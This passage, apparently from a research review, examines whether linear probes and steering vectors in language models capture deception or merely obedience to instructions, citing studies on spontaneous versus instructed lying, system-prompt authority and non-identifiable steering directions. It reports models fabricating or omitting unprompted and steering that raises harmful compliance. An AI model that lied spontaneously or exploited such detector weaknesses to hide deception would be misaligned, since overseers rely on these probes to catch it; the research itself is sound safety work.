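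The probes could have failed without tracking the instruction. Under the conspiracy theorist's prompt, the true answer is also less likely, contradicts the character's beliefs and arguably disobeys the prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues built a separate dataset to test each possibility. In the obedience dataset, for example, the model has to add 7 and 6 and put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, (13), has the wrong brackets, while the incorrect answer, [11], has the right ones. A probe for truth should prefer (13), and a probe for obedience should prefer [11]. Many of the eight existing probes strongly tracked obedience or likelihood, and all eight failed at least one of the three tests. A new probe, trained on elementary facts and on answers that conflicted with an instruction, passed all three.

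*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar weakness, with the user's expectations in place of a formatting rule. In one of its datasets, true statements contradict what the user expects and false statements match it. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth worked on the other types but did poorly on this dataset and on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the types of data did well on all of them. In both studies, training on examples where the competing labels disagree fixed the problem.

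### Steering without an instruction

Steering shows whether a direction can cause lying, and it is best tried on prompts that don't request lies. The spontaneous prompts in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* are of this kind. The study took directions from the last prompt token, rescaled them to a common length, and added or subtracted them at layers 19 to 32. The table gives the judge's average score for each kind of lie, on a scale of 0 to 100.

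| Direction | Fabrication, added | Fabrication, subtracted | Omission, added | Omission, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.2 | 6.2 | 49.7 | 49.7 |
| Instructed | 84.8 | 1.3 | 75.5 | 17.4 |
| Spontaneous | 45.9 | 3.6 | 87.8 | 14.0 |
| Six random vectors | 3.9–7.3 | 4.1–10.5 | 37.1–51.7 | 44.7–59.9 |

Adding the instructed direction made fabrication common in prompts that never mentioned lying. Even when the prompt told the model to be honest, adding this direction raised the fabrication score to 78.3, compared with 22.4 for the spontaneous direction. A direction for general obedience should have made the model more honest under that prompt. The instructed direction must therefore contain something more specific to deception, though this could still be the effect of an instruction to deceive.

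The full results confirm that instructed directions generally steer better than spontaneous ones. The one clear exception is omission on spontaneous prompts, where the spontaneous direction did better both when added and when subtracted.

In the additive model, $u$ can explain why instructed lies give better steering directions but worse detectors. It hurts detection because spontaneous lies don't contain it, and it helps steering if a step along $u$ makes the model lie.

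The vectors also came from different positions. With the spontaneous data, the best detector used activations from the response, while the best steering direction usually came from the last prompt token. At that token, the spontaneous and instructed directions were nearly orthogonal, with cosines of 0.052 for fabrication and 0.008 for omission. When the directions came from the response tokens instead, adding either one to the spontaneous prompts raised fabrication to about 41. The instructed direction's advantage in causing fabrication on those prompts therefore depended on the position, although it remained better at suppressing both kinds of lie.

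The paper suggests that instructed deception is "more explicit and loud" in the activations. A stronger signal can't by itself make a direction steer better, because the study gave all directions the same length, but a weak contrast leaves more noise in the direction. At the last prompt token, probes for spontaneous lies had an AUC of only 0.604. If the scores are normally distributed, lies and honest answers differ there by only about 0.37 standard deviations. Averaging many responses can recover such a small difference, and rescaling then gives the direction the same length as the others. This may be why the spontaneous direction could steer at all from a position where probes barely detected the lies.

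The last prompt token is more informative when the model is about to give a one-word answer. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) used activations at that token in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B to predict whether the model would answer "True" or "False", and the predictions worked under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. But this method predicts only the answer word, and the same word can be honest for one question and a lie for another.

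### A vector for the authority of the system prompt

A direction may also capture that there is an instruction without capturing who gave it. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follow the system prompt when the user's message contradicts it. The model often follows the user in such conflicts, but when one of two conflicting requests claims majority support, it tends to follow that one. Zeng hoped to make the model follow the system prompt in the same way, and subtracted the average activation for system-user conflicts from the average for majority-minority conflicts.

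The test was to swap the system prompt's instruction with the user's, much as Gao and colleagues swapped the meanings of answer letters. In one case, the system prompt required an explanation of linear regression to use the word "like" at least ten times, and the user wanted it used fewer than two times. With strong steering, the model used the word 20 times, as the system prompt required. After the swap, it used the word 339 times, although the system prompt now required fewer than two.

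Zeng concludes that the vector amplified instruction-following in general, whoever gave the instruction. It evidently did not capture the authority of the system prompt. With so few examples, a vector that damages the output could also explain Zeng's results. The text with 339 uses repeats a few words over and over. In another test, one role wanted fewer than five words and the other at least 30. Stronger steering shortened the answers whichever role wanted brevity, and at the highest strength the model wrote nonsense about the capital of China. Random vectors of the same length also shortened answers in one of the two arrangements.

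The labels for both groups came from the type of conflict in the prompt, not from what the model did, and this could have caused the problem. Zeng had also recorded which request each response followed, and classifiers trained on those labels had AUCs above 0.89. Comparing obedient with disobedient responses to conflicts between system and user would have given a more direct vector. This is the same method as building a direction within one instruction group, with obedience as the behaviour.

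### What random vectors rule out

Steering with a random vector of the same length shows how much any push of that size changes the output. This control is needed because random vectors can also make responses honest, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* found in a second measurement. In spontaneous scenarios where the unsteered model had fabricated, subtracting the instructed direction made 96.6% of responses honest, and subtracting the spontaneous direction made 86.2% honest. Random vectors made 35% honest on average.

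Part of the reason may be that the study selected these scenarios because the model had fabricated in them once. In some, the model was presumably close to answering honestly, and almost any disturbance could make it do so. The percentages fit 28 and 25 of 29 scenarios, so the two directions probably differ by three responses.

Random vectors are also an easy control to beat, because they disturb the model much less than extracted directions of equal length do. At a coefficient of −1, random vectors raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of how badly it predicts each next token, from 4.81 to at most 5.21. The instructed fabrication direction raised it to 7.28 when extracted from the last prompt token and to 48.17 when extracted from the response tokens. Beating random vectors shows that a direction affects something the model uses, which could be the instruction, the behaviour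 or fluent writing. A direction built from an unrelated instruction would be a more demanding control.

### Why successful steering does not identify a direction

Adding a vector $v_0$ that later layers ignore doesn't change how a direction steers, which is why Venkatesh and Kurapath call steering vectors "non-identifiable". In their derivation, $J$ is the matrix that says how a small change in the activation changes the model's output scores for each possible next token. If $Jv_0 = 0$, then

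$$J(d + v_0) = Jd + Jv_0 = Jd.$$

In one experiment, researchers took steering directions for five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, and added random vectors at right angles to them. Automatic classifiers scored the steered text for each trait. The scores with and without the extra vector differed on average by 0.119 standard deviations in Llama and 0.131 in Qwen, which most researchers would call negligible.

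They also compared each difference of means with the first principal component of the activations. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. If two vectors of equal length at that angle have the same effect, at least 77% of each vector's squared length must have no effect on later layers. A small difference in scores could also mean that neither vector did much, so it is persuasive only if both clearly changed the trait.

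The outputs differed. In a separate test, Venkatesh and Kurapath made the extra vector as long as the steering direction and found that it changed the next-token scores between 54% and 105% as much as steering did. These results therefore support the weaker claim that quite different vectors can give similar amounts of a trait. That is enough to show that successful steering does not reveal what a direction represents.

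A direction that steers deception well may contain a $u$ that later layers don't use, or its effect may come entirely from $u$. We can't use random vectors to distinguish these cases, because $u$ is a specific direction that the model computes from its prompt and may well use.

The scoring tests don't have this limitation. Adding $v_0$ to a direction changes the score of an activation $h$ by $\langle h, v_0\rangle$, whether or not later layers use $v_0$. A trace of the instruction that later layers ignore therefore still affects the scores when the model disobeys or lies unprompted.

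A researcher can test whether a suspected component also affects steering by removing it from the direction and steering again. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* did this with the difference of means between unsafe and safe responses, after finding that this direction contained components for rejecting requests. Removing one of them from the direction for a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B raised a score for harmful compliance from 0.057 to 0.352. In the three other combinations of model and layer, the score rose by 0.07 or less.

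The researcher could apply the same procedure to the instruction by estimating $u$ from identical text under opposite instructions, removing it from the direction for lying, and comparing the old and new directions at equal length. If $u$ and $w$ overlap, though, removing $u$ also removes part of $w$, so a weaker effect would not prove that the instruction's trace had been causing the lies.
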